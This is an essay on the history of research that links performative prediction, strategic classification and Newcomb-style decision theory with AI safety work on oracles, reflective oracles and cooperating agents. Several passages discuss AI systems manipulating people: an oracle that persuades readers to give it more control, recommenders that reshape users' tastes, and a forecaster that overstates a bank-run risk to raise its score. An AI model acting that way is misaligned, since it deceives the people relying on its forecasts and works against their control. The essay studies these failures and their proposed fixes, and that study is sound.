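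If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Suppose a model forecasts a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists. Similarly, Binmore's ideally rational machines could not correctly predict opponents that do the opposite of whatever they predict.

The researchers also ran a simulation with 18,357 real credit records, in which loan applicants could alter three features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little, and diverged when they could change a lot. A version that adjusts the model in small steps also settled at low values of *ε*, although none of the values tested met the theorem's condition for that method, so the guarantees are evidently conservative.

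### From Morgenstern to strategic classification

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, begins with this argument. Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discovery, published "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" in 1948.

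Two papers of 1954 answered Morgenstern. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices. Both papers asked whether a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. Let *R*(*ŷ*) be the outcome after someone publishes the forecast *ŷ*, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If *R* has no sudden jumps, some forecast satisfies *ŷ* = *R*(*ŷ*):

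1. The outcome cannot be below 0, so *R*(*ŷ*) − *ŷ* is zero or more when the forecast is 0.
2. The outcome cannot be above 1, so *R*(*ŷ*) − *ŷ* is zero or less when the forecast is 1.
3. A quantity that changes without jumps and goes from one side of zero to the other must equal zero somewhere in between.

For example, suppose a candidate would get 30 percent of the vote if the forecast were zero, and would gain half a point for every point forecast. A forecast of 60 percent would then come true.

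Such a forecast is very close to a performatively stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out three differences. The economists considered one central forecast about everyone, whereas a machine learning model makes a separate forecast for each person. People may also respond to the model by changing their own features as well as the outcome. Finally, the economists assumed that a perfect forecast was possible, so a forecast that came true was also the best one. When the outcome is partly random, as with a coin toss, no forecast is perfect, so the stable and optimal models can differ.

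The word "performative" came from the philosopher J. L. Austin by way of sociology. Donald MacKenzie used it for economic theories that change markets when traders apply them. His idea differs somewhat from performative prediction, because using the theory changes the market, rather than a particular forecast doing so. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner admit that their framework leaves it out.

The nearest technical source is *strategic classification*, which Moritz Hardt and three colleagues introduced in 2016. For example, a bank announces a rule for granting loans, and applicants change their features, at some cost, to get a better result. The bank moves first and anticipates this response, so the interaction is a *Stackelberg* game. Perdomo and colleagues show that strategic classification is a special case of their framework, and that the bank's best rule is the performatively optimal model.

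### The paper's 42 references

Performative prediction clearly draws on strategic classification, since Hardt co-wrote both papers and the later one generalizes the earlier. Whether it also draws on the economists is much less certain. The 2020 paper cites MacKenzie and the sociologist Kieran Healy on performativity, but not Morgenstern, Merton, Simon, or Grunberg and Modigliani. Those four sources appear in the survey that Hardt and one of his co-authors wrote a few years later. As with the introduction to the FairBot paper, a history that researchers write afterward need not describe how they reached the idea. Hardt and his co-authors may have worked out the fixed-point argument independently, using standard mathematics.

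None of the 42 references is to safety decision theory or any other AI safety research. The acknowledgements list two funding programs and no individuals. The researchers worked at the University of California, Berkeley, in the same city as MIRI, so they could easily have met people who knew MIRI's work. But working nearby is weaker evidence of contact than the acknowledgement of Christiano in the LOLA paper.

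They didn't need AI safety for their examples either. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale had already warned that a poor credit score raises a person's borrowing costs and so makes insolvency more likely. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a philosophy paper, quotes them as saying that scores "can become self-fulfilling prophecies".

### Oracles that answer questions

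Safety researchers came to the subject through *oracles*, hypothetical AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle sounds safer than an AI that acts in the world, but its answers affect the world too. A very capable oracle might choose answers that persuade people to give it more control.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which gives the answer that would be correct if nobody were going to read it. It works as follows:

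1. The oracle produces its answer, *o*, to a question about some quantity, *F*.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs. No person ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits to find out *F* and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. The reward is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters score best on average by reporting what they actually expect. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)², where *o* is the oracle's answer and *F* is the quantity it predicts. Under this rule, the oracle's best answer is the expected value of *F* given an erasure.

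Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a published forecast, the counterfactual oracle learns to forecast 6. Publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8, so the forecast is wrong, as the oracle's designers intended.

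Perdomo and colleagues would retrain on the published results. The forecast would then rise from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and eventually to 10.5, which is stable because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Both methods address the same problem, but retraining looks for a forecast that remains accurate after publication, while the other method gives up that accuracy so that the oracle has no incentive to account for its own influence.

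Giving up accuracy can make sense when people ask an oracle about future risks. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which develops a variant of the design, points out that these people want the answers to prove false, because they hope to prevent what the oracle describes. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would favor warnings that nobody can act on.

The idea is much closer to safety decision theory in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story by Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. In the story, the makers of a forecasting machine argue over what it will do. One character objects that several forecasts might each come true if the machine announced them, so it would have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that a learning algorithm need not find any such forecast and could go in circles forever, as retraining does in the example with no stable model. The story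 contains no theorems. It appeared on October 15, 2019, according to LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, only months before the first theorems on performative prediction. A later LessWrong post, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, lists another concern raised in the story, that such a machine would nudge the world toward being more predictable.

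### Predicting people or changing them

The optimal coin model does that to the coin. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied the same effect in systems that recommend news. Such a system can raise its accuracy either by predicting its users' clicks better or by changing what users like and driving away the ones who are hard to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same distinction, calling the first method "learning" and the second "steering".

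Krueger and colleagues wanted to know when a learning system will start to influence future events. Many systems have no incentive to, because their training rewards only the accuracy of the current forecast. One test was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next move. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should defect every time, and ordinary learning algorithms nearly always did.

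The result changed when the researchers trained many agents at once and kept replacing the worst performers with copies of the best. Large groups then often learned to cooperate, although each agent still learned only from immediate rewards. In a simulated news service, the same procedure made forecasts more accurate and shifted users' interests faster and further. Regularly moving the agents between copies of the environment didn't work in the news simulation, but it mostly solved the problem in the simple tests, because an agent there no longer benefited from its own earlier moves.

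Even without copying, one standard algorithm cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs when started from a specially chosen point. It rarely changed its move, so a cooperative move usually followed another cooperative move and coincided with a good reward. This correlation led the algorithm to cooperate, much as it would lead an evidential decision theorist to cooperate. The result is connected to the debate over Newcomb's problem, but the paper cites none of the literature on that debate.

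### One problem, two separate treatments

Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote early enough to have influenced the 2020 paper, and Demski's story was publicly available, but the formal content gives no sign that either did. The performative prediction paper uses a distribution map and proves theorems about retraining, while the oracle paper has neither and relies on erasures, which the later paper doesn't use, and scoring rules. The two reference lists share no works.

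Both papers mention stock price forecasts that move the market. This is very weak evidence of a connection, since Grunberg and Modigliani had written about forecasts and prices in 1954. People now use the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" without citing Merton, a good example of what he called obliteration by incorporation. He probably influenced both groups indirectly, but they share only the problem with him, so this influence is not common ancestry.

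The solutions are different ideas, so there is no question of who invented them first. The overlap is the discovery that rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can also reward it for steering the outcome. This follows from the definition of a performatively optimal model, and it is the subject of Krueger and colleagues' paper. That paper cites Armstrong and O'Rourke and thanks the safety teams at DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute. It doesn't cite the performative prediction paper, which doesn't cite any of the safety work either. This looks like independent invention, and descent from the safety work is possible but improbable.

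Even good evidence of descent would add little support to the influence claim. Armstrong listed MIRI as an affiliation, but the counterfactual oracle is a way of designing rewards and doesn't rely on logical dependence or on any of the three safety decision theories.

### Newcomb's problem and ratifiability

Performative prediction and Newcomb's problem are easy to confuse because both involve a predictor. In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses after the predictor has acted, whereas in performative prediction the learner is the predictor, and its forecast causes people to react. Perdomo and colleagues describe *D*(*θ*) as the distribution that results from intervening to set the model to *θ*. Causal decision theory also evaluates an act by the results of intervening, so it recommends the performatively optimal model without appealing to logical dependence.

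A closer parallel is *ratifiability*, a test that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1983. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once you know that you have made it. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes passes this test, but taking one box fails. If you know that you will take one box, the million is probably there, and taking both would get you another thousand.

A stable model passes a very similar test, because nobody who looks at the data it produces would want to replace the model. The optimal coin model fails because the data it produces have a bias of 0.225, so anyone who retrained on them would replace 0.25 with 0.225.

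*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) notes that stable models correspond to Nash equilibria in game theory, and optimal models to Stackelberg equilibria. No player at a Nash equilibrium wants to switch strategies, just as someone who has made a ratifiable choice does not want to change it. A Stackelberg leader commits to a strategy after working out how others will respond.

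The test for stability has the same form as the test for ratifiability but a different meaning. Someone who considers switching in Newcomb's problem is right to treat the contents of the boxes as fixed, but a company that considers switching models would be wrong to treat the data as fixed, because the new model would change them. The causal decision theorist therefore makes the ratifiable choice in Newcomb's problem but generally an unratifiable one in performative prediction. There is no sign that the concept of stability came from philosophy. The 2020 paper cites no work on ratifiability and derives stability from the practice of retraining.

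Anagnostides and colleagues also used the link to Nash equilibria to show how hard it can be to find a stable model. Retraining works if *εβ*/*γ* is below 1. Once it is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem with no known fast method. The problem can be this hard even with a squared loss and data that shift in proportion to the model.

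### Choosing models at random

Some decisions have no ratifiable option. In an example that Gibbard and Harper discussed, a man must go to either Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city he is predicted to choose. Once he has chosen one, he would rather be in the other. The forecast that always proves wrong has the same structure, and randomizing can help in both cases.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) let the learner pick at random from several models. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. Suppose the learner forecasts 0.49 half the time and 0.5 the other half, and the outcome is 1 after the lower forecast and 0 after the higher one. The average loss is about 0.255. The best single forecast for those data is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, so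 the mixture is nearly stable, although no single model is.

They prove that this approach works for every distribution map, including maps with sudden jumps. It requires a *no-regret* algorithm, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Picking at random from all the models the algorithm has produced gives a nearly stable mixture. Many common training methods qualify, which may explain why retraining doesn't fail more often in practice.

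Sudden jumps are common in real life. For example, public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. A tiny change in the forecast can decide whether a student gets that help, and so make a large difference to the outcome.

However, a company might have to deploy a great many models to get a good mixture. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number to roughly *d* log(1/*ε*), where *d* is the number of adjustable parameters and *ε* is now the permitted error. If forecasts have only a weak influence, averaging the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. Like the survey, Farina and Perdomo trace the subject to Morgenstern, Merton, Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani.

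### Scoring rules and honest forecasts

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) brought the two lines together. It takes its question from the literature on oracles and its concepts of stability and optimality from performative prediction, and it cites both. Oesterheld, who had worked on program equilibrium, and Treutlein, who had worked on COLA, wrote it with Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson.

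Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues studied forecasts that do have an effect. An expert reports a probability *p* and, after reporting it, believes the probability is *f*(*p*). The report is honest if *f*(*p*) = *p*.

Their example is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, which was also Merton's example in 1948. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely, so that

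*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The honest reports are 10, 60 and 90 percent. The table gives the expected scores under the quadratic scoring rule, a standard proper rule for which higher scores are better.

| Reported chance of a run | Actual chance after the report | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 10% | 0.82 |
| **60%** | 60% | 0.52 |
| **90%** | 90% | 0.82 |
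| **100%** | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The scoring rule gives the same score to an honest forecast that leaves the bank fairly safe and an honest forecast that probably ruins it. It gives the best score to a dishonest forecast that a run is certain. An AI trained to maximize this score would overstate the danger and make a run more likely than any honest forecast would.

This holds beyond the example and the quadratic score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are cases in which exactly one report is honest and another scores better. This can happen even when changing the report by one percentage point changes the true probability by less than one point. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds to the forecast, the best-scoring report is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of 0 or 100 percent. In their simulations, errors of more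 than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

For questions with two possible answers, one can design a scoring rule that makes the dishonesty as small as one likes if the forecast's influence is limited, but no scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more possible answers.

A better solution is to stop rewarding performative optimality. A performatively stable forecast is always honest, because the expert treats the outcome's probability as fixed when choosing what to report. Repeated retraining, no-regret learning and prediction markets all lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts. For an oracle this is only a partial solution, since a forecast of 90 percent in the bank example is also honest. Oesterheld and colleagues would ideally want a very capable AI not to consider its influence at all, as Armstrong and O'Rourke had tried to ensure.

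So far the borrowing seems to have gone mainly in one direction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, updated in 2025, cites neither this paper nor the earlier work on oracles. They are more interested in the power of large companies to steer people for profit than in the safety researchers' worry about an AI that steers people to improve its score. They estimate that Google could redirect about 30 percent of the traffic to a competing price-comparison site by changing its search rankings.

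## Papers in which the two traditions meet

Most of the academic lines of research began without documented influence from safety decision theory. Some later technical papers did draw on it or on closely related research at MIRI. Several of these papers have safety researchers among their authors, so contact between the two traditions is easy to prove. It is harder to determine how much of each paper came from the safety side and what the paper would lack without it.

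### Reflective oracles

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that know each other's code. If the first is going to show heads, the second can work this out and show tails, but the first can work that out too. The players therefore cannot both make definite moves and predict each other perfectly. Binmore described this difficulty in 1987, and *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes him before offering a way around it.

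Their solution is an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*, which programs can query about other programs, including programs that use the same oracle. Every query has the form "Does program *M* output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer and may choose between them at random.

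That last rule prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and both answers are allowed. Fallenstein and her co-authors proved that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

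An agent can choose between two actions by asking a reflective oracle which has the higher expected utility. When several such agents play a game, they always play a Nash equilibrium, which in Matching Pennies means showing heads half the time. Every Nash equilibrium also corresponds to some reflective oracle.

MIRI supported this research and employed two of the three authors. The third, Christiano, had co-written the FairBot paper. Yet the agents follow causal decision theory, so they would defect against an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fallenstein and colleagues, like decision theorists in AI safety, treat an agent as an ordinary part of the world it reasons about, but they do not use logical dependence.

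### The grain of truth problem

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) applied reflective oracles to an old question in economics. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game will approach a Nash equilibrium if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and respond optimally to them. The theorem requires each player to have given some initial probability to the strategy the other is really using. This condition, called the "grain of truth", is surprisingly hard to guarantee.

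For example, suppose a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma considers only opponents who cooperate until a certain round, or until someone defects against them, and then always defect. The best response to any such belief is another strategy of the same kind, so two of these players satisfy the condition. If they also consider tit-for-tat, the best response is no longer one of the strategies they consider. A Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than everything it considers, so it has not considered another player like itself.

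Leike's group got around this as follows:

1. Take every environment that a program with access to a reflective oracle can simulate.
2. Let an agent spread its initial belief over all of them.
3. The agent can find its best response with the same oracle, so it needs no more power than the programs on the list.
4. An environment that contains other agents of this kind is therefore on the list too, and each agent has a grain of truth about the others.

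Kalai and Lehrer's theorem covers repeated games whose rules the players know. Bayesian agents that must also learn the rules can get stuck. In one example, two agents playing Matching Pennies repeat fixed patterns forever, with one winning two thirds of the rounds, because each began almost certain that if it changed its pattern, it would never be rewarded again. Agents that use *Thompson sampling* avoid this. Each agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to how probable each hypothesis now seems, and acts on it for a while. This makes the agents explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment.

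No computer can run these agents exactly. However, Leike and colleagues showed that an algorithm can approximate a reflective oracle more and more closely, although it cannot calculate how close the approximation is at any point.

The paper's problem and one of its main theorems come from economics. Its agents are modeled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent that considers every computable environment, and its results on exploration come from work that Leike and others had done on such agents. Only three of its twenty references are to MIRI's research, all on reflective oracles and related models. But the paper calls these oracles its central idea, and two of its authors helped invent them. Descent from MIRI's work is therefore established, and without that work the paper would have had no solution to its problem. But the paper draws on MIRI's study of agents that reason about themselves,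 and it cites nothing on timeless, updateless or functional decision theory.

### Agents that predict themselves

Reflective oracles are still in use. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the same solution and uses it to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) appeared three months later. Meulemans, one of its authors, had earlier helped explain why LOLA agents cooperate. The paper's agents predict their own actions as well as what they will observe, so they have to treat themselves as an uncertain part of the universe. They can reason about other agents that run similar algorithms, which leads to forms of cooperation that agents cannot reach if they regard themselves as separate from their environment. This cooperation is closer to Hofstadter's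 superrationality than anything in Fallenstein's paper, where agents play only Nash equilibria.

The resemblance alone doesn't show that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* descends from MIRI's work. The paper presents itself as an extension of AIXI, which Hutter had set out in a book by 2005. It shares the subject of embedded agency with Demski and Garrabrant's paper of that title, but Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had published "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" in 2012. The idea of cooperating with someone who reasons as you do could have come from Hofstadter. One point in favor of descent is that the paper's theory requires agents whose predictions about each other are consistent, which is exactly what reflective oracles were invented to provide. The paper may descend from MIRI's work, but how much it owes to that work is unknown.

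### Newcomb's problem on the sea floor

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) is much less prominent and a harder case. It poses a Prisoner's Dilemma between two underwater robots that cannot communicate. Two oil wells are leaking, and each robot must decide whether to repair a leak. If both do, each loses 2,000. If neither does, each loses 3,000. If only one does, it suffers heavy damage and loses 4,000, while the other loses only 1,000.

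Following Lewis, the three engineers, all at the Technical University of Munich, also treat it as a pair of Newcomb's problems. They compare two expected utilities:

- Repair: −2,000*p* − 4,000(1 − *p*)
- Do not repair: −3,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*)

Repairing is better if *p* is above 0.75. They describe *p* as the probability that the other robot will repair, but the second formula makes sense only if *p* is the probability that the other robot does the same as this one. If *p* had its stated meaning, not repairing would always be better by 1,000. The slip matters because causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about the difference between those two readings.

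A standard learning algorithm faced this choice 10,000 times in each of 50 runs. It learned to repair when *p* was high and not to repair when *p* was low, and it chose roughly at random when *p* was near 0.75. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma it learned to defect, unless each robot received the sum of both payoffs.

The paper's ten references include Nozick and Lewis, as well as Sandholm and Crites, whose early experiments were also a source for research on sequential social dilemmas. None is to AI safety research, which suggests that the engineers took Newcomb's problem directly from philosophy.

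The wording of Meyer's paper suggests otherwise. In September 2014 Soares had published *newcomblike problems are the norm* on his blog and on LessWrong. It argues that people constantly leak information about how they make decisions, and that others act on it, so ordinary life is full of weak versions of Newcomb's problem. Soares wrote that such problems arise for an agent whenever "others have knowledge about its decision process via some mechanism" outside the agent's direct control. Meyer's paper has the same ten words in a nearly identical sentence. Soares also wrote that people read "unconscious or unintentional signals" to build models of how others choose, and then use those models to make their own choices. Meyer's paper makes the same points in the same order, and both passages then conclude that causal decision theory fails.

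Historians of manuscripts look for shared wording like this as evidence of copying. Two people could easily have the same thought about Newcomb's problem, but they would be very unlikely to put it in the same words twice. Both texts could have copied a third, but there is no sign of one. Given the dates, the wording in Meyer and colleagues' paper probably derives from Soares's post, though they never mention him.

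The experiments required only the work of Nozick and Lewis and a textbook algorithm. But the reason for doing them, the argument that dealing with people is more like Newcomb's problem than like an ordinary game, probably came from Soares. A citation count would miss this case.

### When the environment responds to the policy

The Munich algorithm could learn the evidential answer because the simulated prediction matched the action it took with a fixed probability, which an ordinary learning problem can represent. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studied a predictor that knows the agent's policy, meaning its probability of taking each action, and got the opposite result.

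"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" begins with self-driving cars. When other drivers don't know how a car drives, careful driving prevents accidents and has little downside. Once they learn that this type of car always gives way, they cut it off. Being careful on one occasion still has little downside, but being known to be careful may have a large one. A *Newcomblike decision process* models such cases as an ordinary learning environment, except that the rewards and the next state may depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action it takes.

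Their version of Newcomb's problem has small payoffs. Let *q* be the agent's probability of taking one box, which is also the probability that the predictor fills it. The expected rewards are:

- Taking one box: 10*q*
- Taking both boxes: 10*q* + 5
- Following the policy as a whole: *q* × 10*q* + (1 − *q*)(10*q* + 5) = 5 + 5*q*

The best policy is to always take one box, which gives a reward of 10. But whatever *q* is, taking both boxes looks better by 5. A *value-based* learner, which estimates the value of each action and increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate, therefore learns to take both boxes and ends up with a reward of 5.

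The paper's main theorem generalizes this. If the policy of a value-based learner settles down, and its estimates become accurate, it must settle on a ratifiable policy, one whose actions all look best given that the agent is following it. The argument is short:

1. Suppose that the policy settles down. The agent's estimates then approach the true value of each action under that policy.
2. If some other action were better, the agent would eventually notice and take it more often.
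3. The policy would then change, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

This works only if the learner keeps trying every action. A learner that stops exploring may keep taking one box forever, because it never finds out what the second box would have added.

Ratifiable policies always exist if the environment responds to the policy without sudden jumps, but a learner may not be able to reach them. In the Damascus problem, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An algorithm that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't do that, so it never settles. In a variant where dying in Aleppo is less bad, algorithms that randomize more smoothly usually found the right mixture, which is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, if they reduced their randomness slowly.

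Even those algorithms sometimes fail to settle. Bell's group constructed a problem in which they provably never do, and suspected the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is penalized ten times as much as a win is rewarded and the opponent copies the agent's probabilities. In simulations of that game, one kind of learner kept switching the move it played most often, at longer and longer intervals.

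Retraining a performative forecaster has the same weakness, since it can settle only on a stable model, which may not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues had presented that result the year before. Bell's group doesn't cite it and reached ratifiability through philosophy.

Three of the paper's 32 references are to earlier work by Oesterheld, one of its authors, including one piece co-written with Demski and Conitzer. None of the 32 is to a paper on timeless, updateless or functional decision theory. Newcomb's problem, the Damascus problem and ratifiability come from academic philosophers, and the algorithms come from machine learning. The project arose in the AI safety community, and Bell and colleagues thank the 2018 AI Safety Camp on Gran Canaria and the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, for supporting it.

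The safety community also supplied part of the paper's question. Oesterheld had already argued in 2018 that an agent which repeats whatever has worked well ends up following evidential decision theory. But Max Albert and Ronald Heiner had studied adaptation in Newcomb's problem in 2001, so the question was not new to academics. The paper combines the two traditions. It might well not exist without the safety community, but its main theorem doesn't use anything that safety decision theory had added to philosophy.

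### A button that is better left alone

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, went further and let the environment simulate the agent in hypothetical situations. In one example, the agent sees a button a quarter of the time. It gains 1 point for pushing the button and loses 1 for not pushing it. When there is no button, the environment works out what the agent would have done if there had been one, then subtracts a point if the agent would have pushed it and adds a point if not.

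An agent that always pushes the button averages −0.5 per turn, and one that never does averages 0.5. Four standard learning algorithms all scored below zero after 100,000 steps, and the best averaged −0.24. The algorithms could detect the reward from pushing the button, but not the reward they lost elsewhere by pushing it.

This has the same structure as Dai's example of the coin toss, in which an agent should give up $100 because of what a predictor does when the coin lands the other way. The paper doesn't cite Dai. It builds mainly on a measure of machine intelligence that Legg and Hutter published in 2007, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments. Alexander and colleagues do cite Bell's paper and thank James Bell for comments, which proves they had contact with him. The idea may descend from Dai's, but Legg and Hutter's measure is enough to explain how it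 arose.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) draws much more clearly on work from AI safety. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out infra-Bayesianism on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum in 2020 as a theory for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. An infra-Bayesian agent need not assign a probability to every possibility, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case.

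The theory's rule for learning from observations is more unusual. An ordinary Bayesian who sees a coin land heads stops considering tails. An infra-Bayesian agent adds the expected value of the tails branch to its evaluation as a fixed amount. In Dai's example, an agent that pays after seeing heads has nothing left in that branch, but it carries over half of the $10,100 it would have had on tails, or $5,050. An agent that refuses has half of $100 from each branch, or $100 in total. Paying therefore still looks better, as it did before the toss. In this respect the rule has the same effect as Dai's updateless decision theory.

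Aryal's group wrote what they describe as the first working implementation for simple learning problems. In one test, each agent chose between two slot machines, one of which paid out more often. In "risky" worlds, that machine also had a small chance of deducting 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table gives the median amount by which each agent fell short of the best policy.

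| | 99% of worlds risky | 1% of worlds risky |
|---|---|---|
| **Infra-Bayesian agent** | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| **Bayesian with the correct probability** | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| **Bayesian who expects 1% risky worlds** | 609.6 | 0.4 |

Caution therefore helped only when the Bayesian agent was badly wrong about the risk, and it was expensive when the world was mostly safe.

The agent also took one box in Newcomb's problem whenever that was the better policy. With $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the other, taking one box is better if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time. However, the researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent that compared whole policies with the same information would have done as well, even without infra-Bayesianism.

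Five of the paper's fourteen references are to posts on the two forums, and its whole design comes from those posts, which establishes descent. Aryal and colleagues took their account of the Newcomb setting from Bell's group. The academic work they cite includes the standard literature on planning for the worst case, which would have been enough to produce a cautious agent but not the unusual update rule. Like most work on FairBot, this is descent within the safety community. The project was part of SPAR, a program that pairs newcomers with mentors in AI safety research.

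### One framework for three literatures

By 2020 some safety researchers had begun to treat several of the academic lines of research as parts of one subject. In an agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton asks how to prevent powerful AI systems from getting into destructive conflicts. Clifton considers program games as a way for such systems to make credible commitments, and learning equilibrium and LOLA as approaches to cooperation between learning agents.

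The three belong together because in each, someone picks a procedure in advance and has to consider how other people's procedures will react.

All three existed before the agenda, so it could not have influenced their origins, but it did give safety researchers a reason to read them.

### Cooperation between similar agents

Five researchers from both sides then wrote *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). Oesterheld and Treutlein came from AI safety, Foerster had co-invented LOLA, and Conitzer and Roger Grosse were established computer scientists. They returned to Howard's problem that two programs with slightly different texts fail to recognize each other. Their solution is to let each agent see one number indicating how differently the two behave.

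In the simplest version, each player submits a threshold, and the player's agent cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than that. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player nothing. If Player 2 submits a threshold of 1, Player 1 faces these options:

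| Player 1's threshold | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 100% | 100% | 3.0 |
| **0.9** | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| **0.5** | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| **0** | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

Player 1 can defect more only by lowering its threshold. That makes the agents less alike, so Player 2's agent defects more too, and Player 1 loses more than it gains. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to set a threshold of 1. With Howard's payoffs, the gain and the loss from a small change cancel exactly, so this is still an equilibrium, but neither player loses anything by changing its threshold slightly.

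The researchers proved a folk theorem as general as the one for program games. With a suitable measure of difference, any outcome that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves can be an equilibrium. They also showed that more natural measures rule out most of the unfair equilibria. In symmetric games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, under some conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, which is not guaranteed when players have full access to each other's code.

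To test whether neural networks could learn this, they designed a harder Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means closely imitating one complicated function and defecting means imitating another. Each player receives −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. Two networks that took turns adapting to each other always ended up at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs.

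The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against an exact copy of itself and against random networks. This taught it to cooperate when the difference was small and defect when it was large. The networks cooperated almost fully at first and unlearned some of this during the same process of mutual adaptation, but 26 of 28 pairs still partly cooperated at the end, with an average payoff of −2.77. LOLA could also learn to cooperate in this setting, but less reliably.

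The paper's sources are unusually easy to separate. The basic setup is a program game with less information, for which the introduction credits McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz, along with the FairBot paper and its successors. The learning methods come from machine learning. The idea of cooperating with similar opponents comes from the debate over Newcomb's problem, for which the paper cites Lewis, Hofstadter, Drescher and the philosopher Arif Ahmed, among others. According to the paper, this literature had discussed only informally opponents who are similar but not identical.

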